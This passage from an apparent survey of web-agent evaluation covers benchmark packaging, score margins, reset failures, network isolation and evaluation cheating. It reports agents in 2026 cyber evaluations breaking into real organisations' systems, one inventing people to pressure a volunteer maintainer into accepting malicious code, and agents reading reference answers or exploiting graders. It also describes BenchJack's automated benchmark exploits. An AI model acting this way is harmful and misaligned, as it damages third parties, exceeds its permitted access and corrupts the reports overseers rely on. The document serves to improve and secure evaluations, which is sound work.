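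WebArena originally let whoever built the agent choose its browser tools. CUBE requires every benchmark to supply default tools, which gives different laboratories a common starting point. Researchers can still change a setting to replace the defaults, which is useful for studying tools. Two results from the same CUBE package are therefore comparable only if both reports include that setting.

Each package also has to contain a few test tasks and a scripted agent that solves them. An automatic check runs the script and confirms that the reward is 1. This catches broken websites and evaluators that reject a correct solution, but not evaluators that accept every run. A second script that does nothing, and should always fail, would catch those. Zhong and colleagues used both kinds of control on five programming tasks, and found that the correct solutions all passed and the empty ones all failed.

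A separate stress test checks whether resets work, whether simultaneous tasks remain isolated from each other and whether the benchmark stays within its declared memory. A benchmark that passes gets a badge in the registry.

### How widely CUBE is used

In March 2026, Lacoste and colleagues counted nine benchmarks in CUBE format and called this an "early stage". In their comparison, the platform Harbor had adapters for more than 46 benchmarks and AgentBeats covered more than 250. They hope to reach a critical mass by the end of 2026.

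In June 2026, AI Alliance's *CUBE Standard* installation page still labelled the software an alpha version and warned that its interfaces might change. The registry entry for *WebArena Verified* was marked as active and had its test tasks, but nobody had run the stress test. The entry's journal, which is meant to show how reference agents score over time so that researchers notice when a benchmark has drifted, had no submissions. A working package for a web benchmark therefore exists, but there is no evidence yet that separate laboratories get the same result with it.

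The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that hosts the project, describes the standard as vendor-neutral. ServiceNow is the standard's main developer and also maintains BrowserGym and WebArena-Verified, so adoption by competing platforms would be the real test of its neutrality.

One objection Lacoste and colleagues discuss is that researchers could agree on a few well-understood benchmarks instead of connecting hundreds. They reply that developers would tailor their agents to a small set and that such sets lose touch with real use. This reply is convincing if the goal is broad coverage. But for comparing two particular agents, a small set that everyone runs in the same way would help more than a large catalogue from which each laboratory picks its own tests.

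### Legal notices on cloned websites

The registry has a field for warnings about copyrighted material and copied websites. The entry for *WebArena Verified* carries the notice "Live Website Clone" because the package runs stand-ins for six web platforms. It also lists an MIT licence for the code that connects the benchmark to CUBE and an Apache 2.0 licence for the benchmark. Neither the benchmark's original authors nor the AI Alliance has verified the Apache licence, and the entry includes advice to check it before any commercial use.

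The word "clone" covers different cases. WebArena mostly runs real open-source applications, so a dispute would more likely concern the data that Zhou and colleagues sampled from public websites. REAL raises different questions because it imitates the design of well-known companies' sites. The notice flags a possible problem but does not establish whether a laboratory may use or publish the material. A laboratory that has to leave out some sites for legal reasons would be running a different benchmark and should say so next to its score.

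### Any agent that starts from a command line

Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *SentinelBench*, place far fewer demands on the agent. Their benchmark has 100 tasks in ten imitation websites, most of which require the agent to wait for something, such as a new job advertisement that mentions a certain skill. Any web agent can take part if a text command can start it and its program exits when it has finished. A run has six steps:

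1. The runner loads the starting data and schedules the events.
2. It inserts the instruction and a web address into the command and runs it.
3. The clock starts when the agent's browser opens the address, so a slow start does not count against the agent.
4. The agent watches the site, acts if necessary and opens a contact form when it believes the task is done.
5. The server checks the result, using a database query for tasks that require a change.
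6. The runner resets the databases.

In 20 tasks the awaited event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it keeps waiting until the end. An agent that always reports success shortly before time runs out could pass many of the other tasks, but it would fail these.

The rule lets the benchmark include commercial agents whose inner workings are hidden from outsiders. But the runner cannot record what the agent saw or how many tokens it used, so Maldaner and colleagues rely on a file in which the agent reports its own token use. Figures reported in good faith can still be wrong, as the double counting on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* showed.

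Such a benchmark compares complete agents, and small differences inside them can affect both success rates and cost. Maldaner and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 either a tool that pauses for a chosen time or one that waits until the page meets a described condition. In tasks of up to ten minutes, the model succeeded in 68% with the simple pause and 75% with the conditional wait. When they extended the tasks to as long as 40 minutes, the success rates fell to 56% with the pause and 69% with the conditional wait, and the median cost per task was $4.65 and $0.48, respectively.

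Maldaner and colleagues attribute most of the 7-point gap on the shorter tasks to those in which nothing happens, but their figures by category suggest a more mixed result. The conditional wait gained five tasks in which nothing happens and six in which the agent only had to watch, but lost four in which the agent also had to act. A developer whose agent mostly has to act might therefore prefer the simple pause, despite its cost.

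### The same interface does not make two tests equivalent

In 2024, Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues used BrowserGym to run the same agent with different models on several benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 36.2% to 31.4% on WebArena, but GPT-4o won by 26.7% to 21.0% on VisualWebArena, where the tasks depend on images. The models are old, but the results show that the better model can depend on the benchmark even when the interface is the same. Averaging each model's scores would hide this, and adding another benchmark with images would change the averages.

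Even the same tasks can lead to different conclusions under different conditions. Zhong and colleagues used WebArena Verified to compare two controllers, which are programs that manage many runs but do not choose the agent's clicks. One discards unusable runs, such as those without a final verdict. The other changes how many agents work at once when runs start to queue for the evaluator. They measured the area under a curve of reward against elapsed time, so a controller scored higher if successes came sooner.

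Under clean conditions, the controller that discards runs did better than the other, scoring 0.0519 against 0.0451. Under a "medium live-stressed" setting, its score fell by about a third to 0.0351, while the other controller's hardly changed, at 0.0449. The ranking reversed in the same way in all 12 comparable combinations of two programs for serving the model, two random seeds and three budgets.

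Zhong and colleagues explain that delays and queues matter more in the stressed setting. But the clean baseline used replay-oriented runs, so the switch to live operation may also have contributed to the difference. The 12 combinations share two controllers and one benchmark, so they are much weaker evidence than 12 separate experiments. The study does not establish that agents would rank differently under stress, but it gives a good reason to report the operating conditions alongside the tasks and the evaluator.

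### Missing tasks and crashed runs

*Web$hell* leaves out 23 of WebArena Verified's 812 tasks because the Wikipedia data for them was not downloadable. The best agent solved 67.9% of the other 789, or about 536 tasks. On the full set, it would have scored between 66.0% (failing all 23) and 68.8% (solving all 23). The next agent solved about 456, so the missing tasks could not have changed which agent came first, though they could have if the gap had been only two points.

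A shared benchmark needs an archive that keeps every file for as long as people cite the scores. A version number is not enough, because a file can disappear while the version still exists. CUBE's registry would not be enough either, because it stores descriptions and leaves the code and data on other servers.

Technical failures can also leave runs missing. *WebAnything* compares a model before and after training on 45 easy tasks from another benchmark, Odysseys. One run of the trained model failed for technical reasons, so the comparison uses the 44 tasks with valid runs from both models. On these, the original model met 41 of 208 conditions (19.7%) and the trained model met 54 (26.0%). The original model scored 21.1% on all 45 tasks. Comparing that score with the trained model's 26.0% would have reduced the apparent gain from 6.3 to 4.9 points because of one task.

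Dropping crashed runs is fair only if the agent did not cause the crash. An agent that opens hundreds of tabs until the browser fails should not get a better score for it. When the cause is uncertain, a laboratory can publish two scores, one that excludes the crashed runs and one that counts them as failures.

### How precise a score is

Suppose an agent solves a share $p$ of $N$ independent tasks. The 95% margin of error is approximately

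$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At a success rate of 60%, it depends on the size of the benchmark as follows.

| Number of tasks | Example | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 812 | WebArena and WebArena Verified | 3.4 |
| 258 | WebArena Verified Hard, software release | 6.0 |
| 165 | WebArena-Lite | 7.5 |
| 137 | WebArena Verified Hard, paper | 8.2 |
| 112 | REAL | 9.1 |

A score of 60% on the 137-task set is therefore compatible with a long-run success rate of about 52% to 68%. Readers also have to check which margin a paper gives. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues report 36.2% ± 1.7 for Claude on WebArena, but the 1.7 is one standard error, so the 95% margin is about twice as large.

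### Tasks made from one template

The formula assumes that success on one task reveals nothing about success on another. That is not true of WebArena's template-made tasks. Statisticians describe the similarity between tasks from the same template with a correlation $\rho$. If each template has $k$ tasks, the margin becomes

$$m_{\text{template}} = m\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, about 3.4 each on average. If results on tasks from the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% margin of error at a 60% success rate grows from 3.4 to about 5.0 percentage points. If an agent always solved either all or none of a template's tasks, the margin would be 6.2 points, the same as for 241 independent tasks. Templates of unequal size would usually widen the margin further.

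Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues list WebArena as having 812 templates and calculate their standard errors from 812 runs, so their margins of error are probably too narrow. *TimeWarp* avoids templates because they tend to produce redundant tasks. But its 1,386 tasks are 231 goals repeated on six versions of each website, and an agent that misunderstands a goal may fail it on all six. If an agent scores 60% across the 1,386 tasks, the margin of error is between 2.6 points (if results on the six versions are independent) and 6.3 points (if the agent always passes or fails all six).

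### Comparing two agents task by task

Suppose agent A solves 487 of 812 tasks (60.0%) and agent B solves 463 (57.0%). If a reader knows only these totals and treats the results as independent, the margin of error for the difference is 4.8 points, so A's 3-point lead could easily be due to chance.

The results for individual tasks contain more information. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only A solved and $c$ the number that only B solved. The difference is $(b-c)/N$, and its 95% margin is approximately

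$$m_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

If A solved 64 tasks that B failed, and B solved 40 that A failed, the margin of error is 2.5 points and A's lead is unlikely to be chance. If those counts were 162 and 138, each agent's total would be unchanged, but the margin would be 4.2 points and the lead would not be convincing. Tasks that both agents solve or both fail cancel out, which removes much of the noise from differences in task difficulty. For tasks made from templates, the researcher should first average the differences within each template, or the margin will again be too narrow.

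This comparison is possible only if both laboratories publish a result for every task. In SentinelBench, for example, the conditional wait led the other waiting tool by 13 points on the longer tasks, but the margin calculated from the totals alone is about 13.3. The individual results might resolve this discrepancy without another run.

### Repeated runs and NIST's guidance

The margin means something different if a reader cares only about these particular tasks. Suppose an agent always solves 50% of the 812 tasks, never solves another 30%, and solves the remaining 20% half the time. Its average is 60%, but chance affects only the last group, so a repeated run would usually land within about 1.5 points of that. Repeating the benchmark reduces this uncertainty, but it doesn't measure how the agent would do on tasks outside the benchmark.

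AI 800-3, a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy". According to the trade news site Executive Gov, the first refers to a fixed set of questions and the second to a wider population of similar ones. A laboratory that reports a margin should state which of the two it means.

The report recommends statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability together, much like the regression Wu and colleagues used for WebTrap Farm. NIST tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. All three benchmarks consist of questions, so the results do not cover agents working on websites that can crash or change during a run.

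A second document, AI 800-2, describes voluntary practices for running and reporting automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a first draft until 31 March 2026. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who study agent reliability argued that accuracy alone is not enough. For instance, two agents can both average 60% even if one solves the same tasks every time and the other solves different ones in each run.

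NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on automated evaluations, applies in part to agents but does not cover the special problems of testing them, such as reliability, harness design and the configuration of the test environment. For these, it refers readers to the NIST draft and other guides. The more specific rules for web agents still come from individual benchmarks, such as the instructions in Emergence WebVoyager on locations, CAPTCHAs and expired tasks.

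## Isolating runs from each other and from the internet

Repeated runs of a benchmark are comparable only if the website starts in the same state each time. Suppose a test shop has one pair of sneakers left in the right size. If one agent buys it, the next agent will find the size sold out and fail, even if it is just as capable. Experimenters prevent this by resetting the shop before each run or by giving each run its own copy. They also have to keep agents from reaching anything outside the experiment.

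### Resets and separate copies

A reset has to cover more than the shop's database. The browser may still hold the previous agent's cookies, and the search index may list products that are not in the restored database. If the site has its own clock, the reset has to set it back too, because a voucher in the starting data may otherwise have expired.

Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues restore the containers of WebArena and VisualWebArena before they test each new agent, but not before each task, so an agent works through WebArena's 812 tasks on websites that it has already changed. To limit the effect of these changes, BrowserGym lists which tasks should run before others. For example, a task that asks for the number of orders could come before one that places an order. This works only if agents make no unexpected changes, such as ordering two items instead of one.

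Running tasks in a fixed order is also slow. AgentLab can run up to 20 tasks at once on a laptop and 50 to 100 on a server, but the fixed order limits it to between two and four on these two benchmarks. If a task takes three minutes, one pass through WebArena takes about ten hours with four tasks at a time and less than an hour with 50.

Separate copies solve both problems, and the mock sites by Emelyanov and colleagues use them. Each copy of a full application such as Magento needs its own memory and time to start. The copies must also be separate in every part that an agent can write to. If 50 shops share one mail server, an agent may find another agent's messages there.

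### Successes left over from earlier runs

*Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a reset that silently failed during experiments on whether agents should see pages as text, as screenshots or as both. The experiments ran three models on VisualWebArena and two of them on WebArena. On the forum site, the setting that should have triggered a reset did nothing, so if an agent subscribed to a forum, the subscription was still there for later runs.

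The evaluator scores nine of the VisualWebArena tasks by reading the list of subscriptions in the site's sidebar. It counted 37 successes on these tasks, but in six of those successes the agent had never opened the forum it was supposed to visit. An earlier run had left the site in the state that the evaluator checks for.

The six leftover successes are a small share of the 645 in the whole study, but they changed one of its results. Three of them came from Gemma-3-4B, a small model, when it received pages as text. With these included, the model scored 2.96 percentage points higher on the forum site with text alone than with text and screenshots (95% interval 0.49 to 5.91). Without them, the lead was 1.48 points (95% interval −0.49 to 3.45), so it could have been due to chance.

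When Wei and colleagues extended the audit to WebArena in August 2026, they found no such cases among 37 successes. They treat this as a lower bound, because an agent can also open the right forum, see that the button already reads "Unsubscribe" and stop. They confirmed by hand that this happened in one run. Stopping was sensible, since the user wanted to be subscribed, but the run did not test whether the agent could subscribe.

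Leftover data can also turn a success into a failure. Wei and colleagues excluded one task because its evaluator checks only that three forums are absent from the sidebar, so an agent that does nothing passes. If the site is not reset between runs, an agent that completed this task correctly could still fail because an earlier agent had subscribed to one of those forums.

A runner could run the evaluator once before the agent starts, which would catch many successes caused by changes left over from earlier runs. If the site already passes, either the reset failed or the task is faulty. To catch leftover changes that cause failures, the runner would have to compare the site's data with a saved copy of the starting state.

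Better resets should also make repeated scores less noisy. When Wei and colleagues reran the largest model on the classified-advertisement site, between 12.1% and 14.3% of tasks switched between success and failure. A smaller model, which they hosted themselves, gave identical replies when they replayed 133 of its steps, but 6% of its outcomes still changed in a small set of repeated runs. Those changes must have come from differences in the model's input, such as altered site data, an expired login or new identifiers for page elements.

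### Links that lead out of the test

Agents working on WebArena and VisualWebArena tasks reached the public internet, even though researchers host the benchmarks' sites themselves. Posts on the forum site link to real web pages, and nothing stopped the agents from following those links. According to Wei and colleagues, between 1.05% and 2.13% of the steps in forum tasks took place outside the test, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the range for VisualWebArena alone was 1.71% to 2.13%. Agents left the test in 200 of 4,938 forum runs, or about 4%. On the classified-advertisement site, which has few outside links, at most 0.16% of steps took place outside the test.

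No agent had to get around a barrier to do this, and opening a link in a forum post is ordinary behaviour. But the results then depend partly on pages that can change or disappear. An agent that can open an outside page may also be able to fill in a form there.

### Cyber evaluations that reached real systems

Far more serious cases came to light in July and August 2026, mainly involving cyber evaluations rather than ordinary web benchmarks. Cyber evaluations ask agents to break into invented targets, often with the public product's safeguards switched off, so these agents were much more likely to attack something than agents doing web benchmark tasks such as shopping.

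In the best-known case, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI (2026), the tests ran in a highly isolated environment, where the models could obtain software packages only through an internal service. OpenAI wrongly assumed that this would keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents trying to solve the test broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Agents also used the package service to exchange messages, so the runs were not isolated from each other either.

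Hugging Face had no way of knowing that this was a test. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company disclosed the attack and notified law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its models on 20 July.

OpenAI could have stopped earlier. Its technical report describes an alert on 27 June about suspicious activity inside its research network. Staff traced the activity to the same kind of evaluation, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

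The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that provided the test environment. In the worst case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful code from a model ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published the report, and neither had noticed anything.

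The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer who maintains it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had wrongly assumed that agents would use the connection only for their tools. The risk had been acceptable with earlier models, but AISI did not reconsider it soon enough as models improved.

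Anthropic's six runs amount to about one in 23,500 and AISI's ten to one in 12, but the rates are not comparable because Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations, across many evaluations, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action in a single evaluation where every agent was online. Nine of AISI's ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts, and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which made 35. AISI's runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the public internet that later agents found and used. Resetting AISI's own machines would not have removed those accounts and instructions.

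People disagree about how much the set-up was to blame and how much the models were, and even Anthropic's own statements differ. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also faults the models for explaining away evidence that the systems were real and for being willing to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release had given no warning of problems this severe. One model stopped by itself when it recognised a target as real, but Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and never stopped because of it. A benchmark that accepts any agent therefore cannot rely on the agent to respect the limits of the test.

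### Containment in layers

Anthropic concluded that it had depended largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. With several layers, one mistake does less damage. Each layer also removes something a real user could do, but a simulated service can partly restore it. The table applies this idea to web benchmarks. The replacements it lists are proposals, and only the connected services in *From the Wild Web to the Zoo* come from a tested system.

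| Layer | What it does | What the agent loses | Simulated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private network | Gives the browser no route to the internet | Outside links, maps, logins through another company | Local servers that stand in for those companies |
| List of permitted destinations | Blocks every address that is not on it | Search engines and unplanned visits to other sites | A search service for a fixed collection of saved pages |
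| Invented identities and credentials | Ensures that names, passwords and cards work only in the test | Real identity checks and text messages | A mock phone and identity service that issues codes |
| Spending limits | Cap payments, requests and model fees | Real purchases and unlimited attempts | A mock bank that refuses the card when the balance runs out |
| Outside monitoring | Checks actions from a machine that the agent cannot reach | Immediate, uninterrupted action | A site clock that pauses during each check |
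| Stop procedure | Ends runs and cuts their connections | Tasks that go on for days unattended | A faster clock, so that a parcel arrives within minutes |

For cyber tests, Anthropic now asks its partners to permit only one outside connection, to the model, and to check this before every evaluation. A web benchmark can be stricter because only the harness needs to contact the model. The experimenter can run the browser inside the private network and the harness outside it, and pass only page descriptions and clicks between them. This does not work for commercial agents whose browser runs on the company's servers. The replica site then has to be reachable from the internet, and the experimenter cannot block the browser's access to other sites.

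OpenAI now restricts high-risk runs with two separate sets of network controls, so that if one fails, the other still contains the run. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can reach. This matters for realistic test webs because every mail server or mock bank is another program that may have flaws.

An invented name can also match a real company's web address, as the fictional target's name did in the most serious of Anthropic's incidents. Addresses ending in ".test" or ".example" avoid this because internet standards reserve them so that nobody can own one, but the agent can see from the ending that the site is not real. A laboratory could instead register a plausible address itself, so that if the isolation failed, a stray request would reach only the laboratory's own server.

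A spending limit has to be enforced even if the experimenter gives the agent no money. In one of Anthropic's runs, the model tried several ways to raise money for a phone number, though none worked. For web tests, a limit on the number of requests may matter more than a spending limit, since an agent stuck in a loop can send thousands of requests without spending any money.

Anthropic also recommends stating the limits of the test as instructions. If the internet connection turns out to be open, "You should not access the internet" still applies, but "You do not have internet access" is false and may lead a model to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In a web task, the instruction could be to use only the named shop, as a real user might ask. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and harness of its public coding product cut attacks on systems outside the test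 to less than 1% of their previous rate. This result is encouraging for that product, but a shared benchmark has to accept agents with other harnesses.

Impossible tasks need extra caution because Anthropic and AISI observed that agents look for other routes when the intended one is missing, although some of AISI's agents went too far even when they had the information they needed. Anthropic therefore asks its partners to confirm that every task can be solved. Deliberately impossible tasks like those in WebArena are still useful, but they should be run on websites that agents cannot leave.

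Monitoring helps only if someone acts on the alerts. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI had general security monitoring but no live monitoring of the evaluation, so the agents' activity, which began on 25 July, continued until the 28th. After the alert, AISI ended all runs within about an hour. Under a rule OpenAI has since adopted for its most severe alerts, on-call staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule might have changed the decision of 27 June.

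Runs that the monitor stops need a separate category in the results. Dropping them could raise the agent's score, as with crashes that the agent causes, and counting them as ordinary failures would hide the danger. Someone also has to check these runs for false alarms.

### What live tests owe to outsiders

On a live website, the owner and the other visitors become part of the experiment, usually without knowing it. The owner has agreed to receive visitors, but not necessarily automated ones, which many sites' terms of use prohibit. WorkArena avoids this problem because its tasks run on demonstration copies of ServiceNow's software that the company provides. Asking other owners for permission would be fairer, but it could distort the results. Owners who agree may have sites that are easier for agents to use, and they may simplify their sites once they know about the test.

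A reasonable compromise would depend on what the agent does. Reading a few pages on a large public site burdens the owner about as much as a human visit, so if the site's terms allow automated access, a laboratory could do this without asking permission. Anything that changes the site, such as an order, a post or a new account, needs either the owner's permission or a replica.

The burden on a site can grow quickly when many laboratories share a benchmark. Suppose 50 teams each test 20 versions of their agents three times on the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web, and each task takes 30 page views. They would load 27 million pages, or about 200,000 for each of the 136 websites. A small museum might notice that traffic, though a large retailer hardly would. Agents can also cost a business money without slowing its site down, for instance by clicking on its pay-per-click advertisements. A shared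 benchmark could limit these burdens by capping the total monthly runs on each site across all teams.

Agents may also inconvenience other users. Other guests could not book the restaurant tables that agents had reserved for Wu and Marshall until somebody cancelled the reservations. Blocking the final request, as *ClawBench* does, prevents a purchase but not every effect before it. For example, a theatre may hold a seat as soon as a visitor selects it, so an agent that never pays can still keep a customer from getting that seat. In AISI's case, a volunteer spent time reviewing code and replying to people who did not exist.

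When a test affects outsiders, the laboratory has to tell them and repair what it can. AISI worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind and inform the users the agents had contacted. Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days after identifying all of its incidents, but still had not managed to reach one of them when it published its report.

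Website owners could find the responsible laboratory sooner if each agent's browser named the benchmark and a contact address in its requests. But a site could then block the agents or treat them differently, which would change the test result. A laboratory could instead send all its traffic from a fixed set of IP addresses and publish the list. An owner could look up an address after an incident, and few sites would check the list beforehand.

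## Keeping answers and scoring out of the agent's reach

A private network keeps an agent away from real shops, but the agent could still read a file of correct answers on its own machine. That would raise its score without making it better at using websites. The score can also rise if the evaluator relies on data that the agent can change, if the model saw the tasks in training, or if the agent finds the answers online during the run.

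*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), distinguishes two kinds of cheating. In "solution contamination", the agent obtains information that gives away the solution. In "grader gaming", it exploits a gap in the scoring. The two problems need different remedies, because hiding the answers does not help if the evaluator accepts wrong ones.

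### The Berkeley audit

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of eight agent benchmarks through the university's Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that, without solving a single task, their program scored 100% or close to it on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants) and 73% on OSWorld (a set of desktop tasks).

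Wang, Li and colleagues followed in May with *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), which reports results for ten benchmarks, including WebArena. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, look for eight kinds of flaw and write a program that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks. The program must start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model during a run. These programs scored nearly perfectly on nine of the ten. The nine now included OSWorld, probably because the team had found a better exploit since April.

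BenchJack reported 219 flaws in all. Two of them caused most of the problems in WebArena: the agent could reach the reference answers, and the string matching was too lenient. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) had already listed the string matching as a problem.

The most common major flaws in the ten benchmarks came from not separating the agent from the evaluator. In some benchmarks, both run in the same container, so the agent can alter the files or programs that produce its score. In others, the evaluator accepts a result from the agent's side without checking it.

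The Berkeley team also had a coding agent repair each benchmark, then ran BenchJack again. After one round of repairs, BenchJack's new program still passed 52 of WebArena's 812 tasks (6%), and within three rounds it passed none. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that runs the agent's code and the tests in one container, the new program still passed 400 of 500 tasks after the first round. The best predictor of whether repairs held was whether the evaluator read data from a different process, container or user account than the agent's. Without that separation, changes to the code could make cheating take more work but could not prevent it.

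A result of zero means that BenchJack found no further exploit in WebArena, but a more capable tool might find one. The auditors made the repairs themselves, and WebArena's maintainers do not appear to have published any. *WebArena Verified* had already replaced the lenient text matching before the audit, but it was not one of the ten benchmarks tested. Its evaluator still needs the reference answers, so a laboratory that runs it has to keep them away from the agent.

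### Whether published scores were inflated

The audit shows that someone could forge a WebArena score, but not that anyone has. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show models using these exploits in normal runs, and that some might be hard for a model to build. BenchJack had also studied the scoring code beforehand, which an agent working on a shopping task would normally have no reason to do. Published WebArena scores have stayed well below 100%, so probably none of these agents used an exploit on every task, although some may have used one on a few.

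There is direct evidence that cheating inflates scores on programming benchmarks. IQuest-Coder-V1's published score on SWE-bench was 81.4%, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct solutions from the project's version history. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's own logs of programming and cyber tasks and found successful cheating in between 0.1% and 4.8% of them, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating. These figures are lower bounds. For web tasks, the clearest evidence is still the eight AssistantBench runs, found through the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, in which agents looked up the reference answer.

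An agent that finds a leaked answer might have solved the task without it. Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that agents answer by searching the web, after an improved check of the logs flagged 11 questions that the model had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still answered eight correctly. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered it almost four times as much.

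### Answers from memory and from search

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests how much of BrowseComp models can answer without searching. With no tools and four attempts per question, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% correctly at least once, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. With search, they reached 73.0% and 69.8%. Although MiniMax M2.5 scored slightly higher with search, search helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro more, adding roughly 62% of the questions it could not answer from memory, compared with roughly 51% for MiniMax M2.5.

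The paper then introduces 335 new questions, each depending on a little-known fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and their ranking changed. The new questions took people about as much effort as the old ones, so the drop is probably not due to harder questions. The drop does not prove that the models had memorised BrowseComp, because a model can also work out an old answer from general knowledge.

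Leaks during the search are harder to measure. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a research agent on six sets of medical questions. On the most exposed set, MedMCQA, the agent found a page with both the question and its answer in nearly a quarter of cases. The paper concludes that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4% on a set of 149 biology and chemistry questions. This figure appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those for which the search returned no suspicious web addresses (20.8%). The two groups may differ in difficulty, and the agent found a full answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points. On two of the other sets, the agent did better when no suspicious address appeared.

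No comparable measurement seems to exist for tasks like WebArena's. The effect could well be smaller for tasks that change a site, because an agent that already knows which sneakers to buy must still place the order, though the model may also remember how the software works. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that prior knowledge counts as contamination only if it lets a system reach the score by a route other than the claimed skill. By this definition, knowing Magento's menus is part of the skill if the benchmark is presented as a test of work in Magento, but contamination if it is presented as a test of how an agent copes with an unfamiliar shop.

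### What each remedy costs

Angulo and colleagues describe five ways for information about an answer to reach a model. In training, the model may have seen the task itself, the material behind the task, a later event that settled the answer, or many other tasks with the same pattern. During the run, it may find the answer. A hidden test set keeps the task out of training and, as long as nobody leaks it, also stops an agent from looking up the task online, so their claim that it prevents only the first problem is slightly too strong. But a hidden task about a product from a well-known catalogue could still be easy for a model that has read the catalogue.

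| Remedy | What it makes harder | What remains possible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring machine | Reading the answers or changing the evaluator | Remembering answers; exploiting lenient rules | More work to set up |
| Hidden test set | Training on the tasks; looking them up | Recognising the source material or the pattern | Outsiders cannot check the tasks or the scoring |
| Newly written tasks | Remembering earlier tasks | Recognising the pattern; reading answers during the run | New scores are not directly comparable with old ones |
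| No brand names | Remembering how a particular site works | Recognising the software or the type of task | The site looks less real |
| Log review | Cheating unnoticed during a run | Using an answer from memory | Reviewers' time; published logs reveal the tasks |

Scoring on a separate machine limits openness the least, because the tasks and the code can stay public. The agent's machine would hold only the browser and, if necessary, the harness. After the run, the runner would copy the agent's answer and the website's database to a second machine that holds the reference answers. Scoring from saved files, as in WebArena Verified, suits this arrangement if the agent cannot edit the files first. Sites like those in WebForge and REAL are harder to protect because they keep their data in the browser, which the agent controls.

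An experimenter using live websites cannot cut the internet connection. She can block pages known to contain answers, but the medical answers also appeared on forums and exam preparation sites, so blocking only dataset sites would have missed many of them. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends stating the rules clearly in the instructions and enforcing them, for example by failing runs that break them. Enforcement is essential, and Angulo and colleagues do not accept instructions alone as a safeguard, because instructions work only if the agent complies.

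CAISI also suggests scoring agents with checks they do not know about. In the sneaker task, a hidden check could count the orders. The check would have to follow from the user's request, or agents would fail for breaking a rule nobody gave them.

Newly written tasks lose their advantage over time. The 335 questions in *LiveBrowseComp* will become training material, and replacing them takes a lot of work. Three people tried to solve each question, and it was dropped if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes. Generating tasks automatically takes less work. Yuan and colleagues do this for WebForge and also conceal the answers, but new tasks from the same generator may share patterns that a model can learn.

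Angulo and colleagues propose a test that could show whether removing brand names, as in WebPageBench, affects scores. The experimenter decides in advance which names and numbers can be changed without altering the skill required, then publishes the scores on both versions. If an agent solved 70% of the tasks in a shop with a famous name and 55% in the same shop under an invented name, familiarity with the brand would be a likely explanation, but the agent might also have recognised the invented shop as a test and behaved differently.

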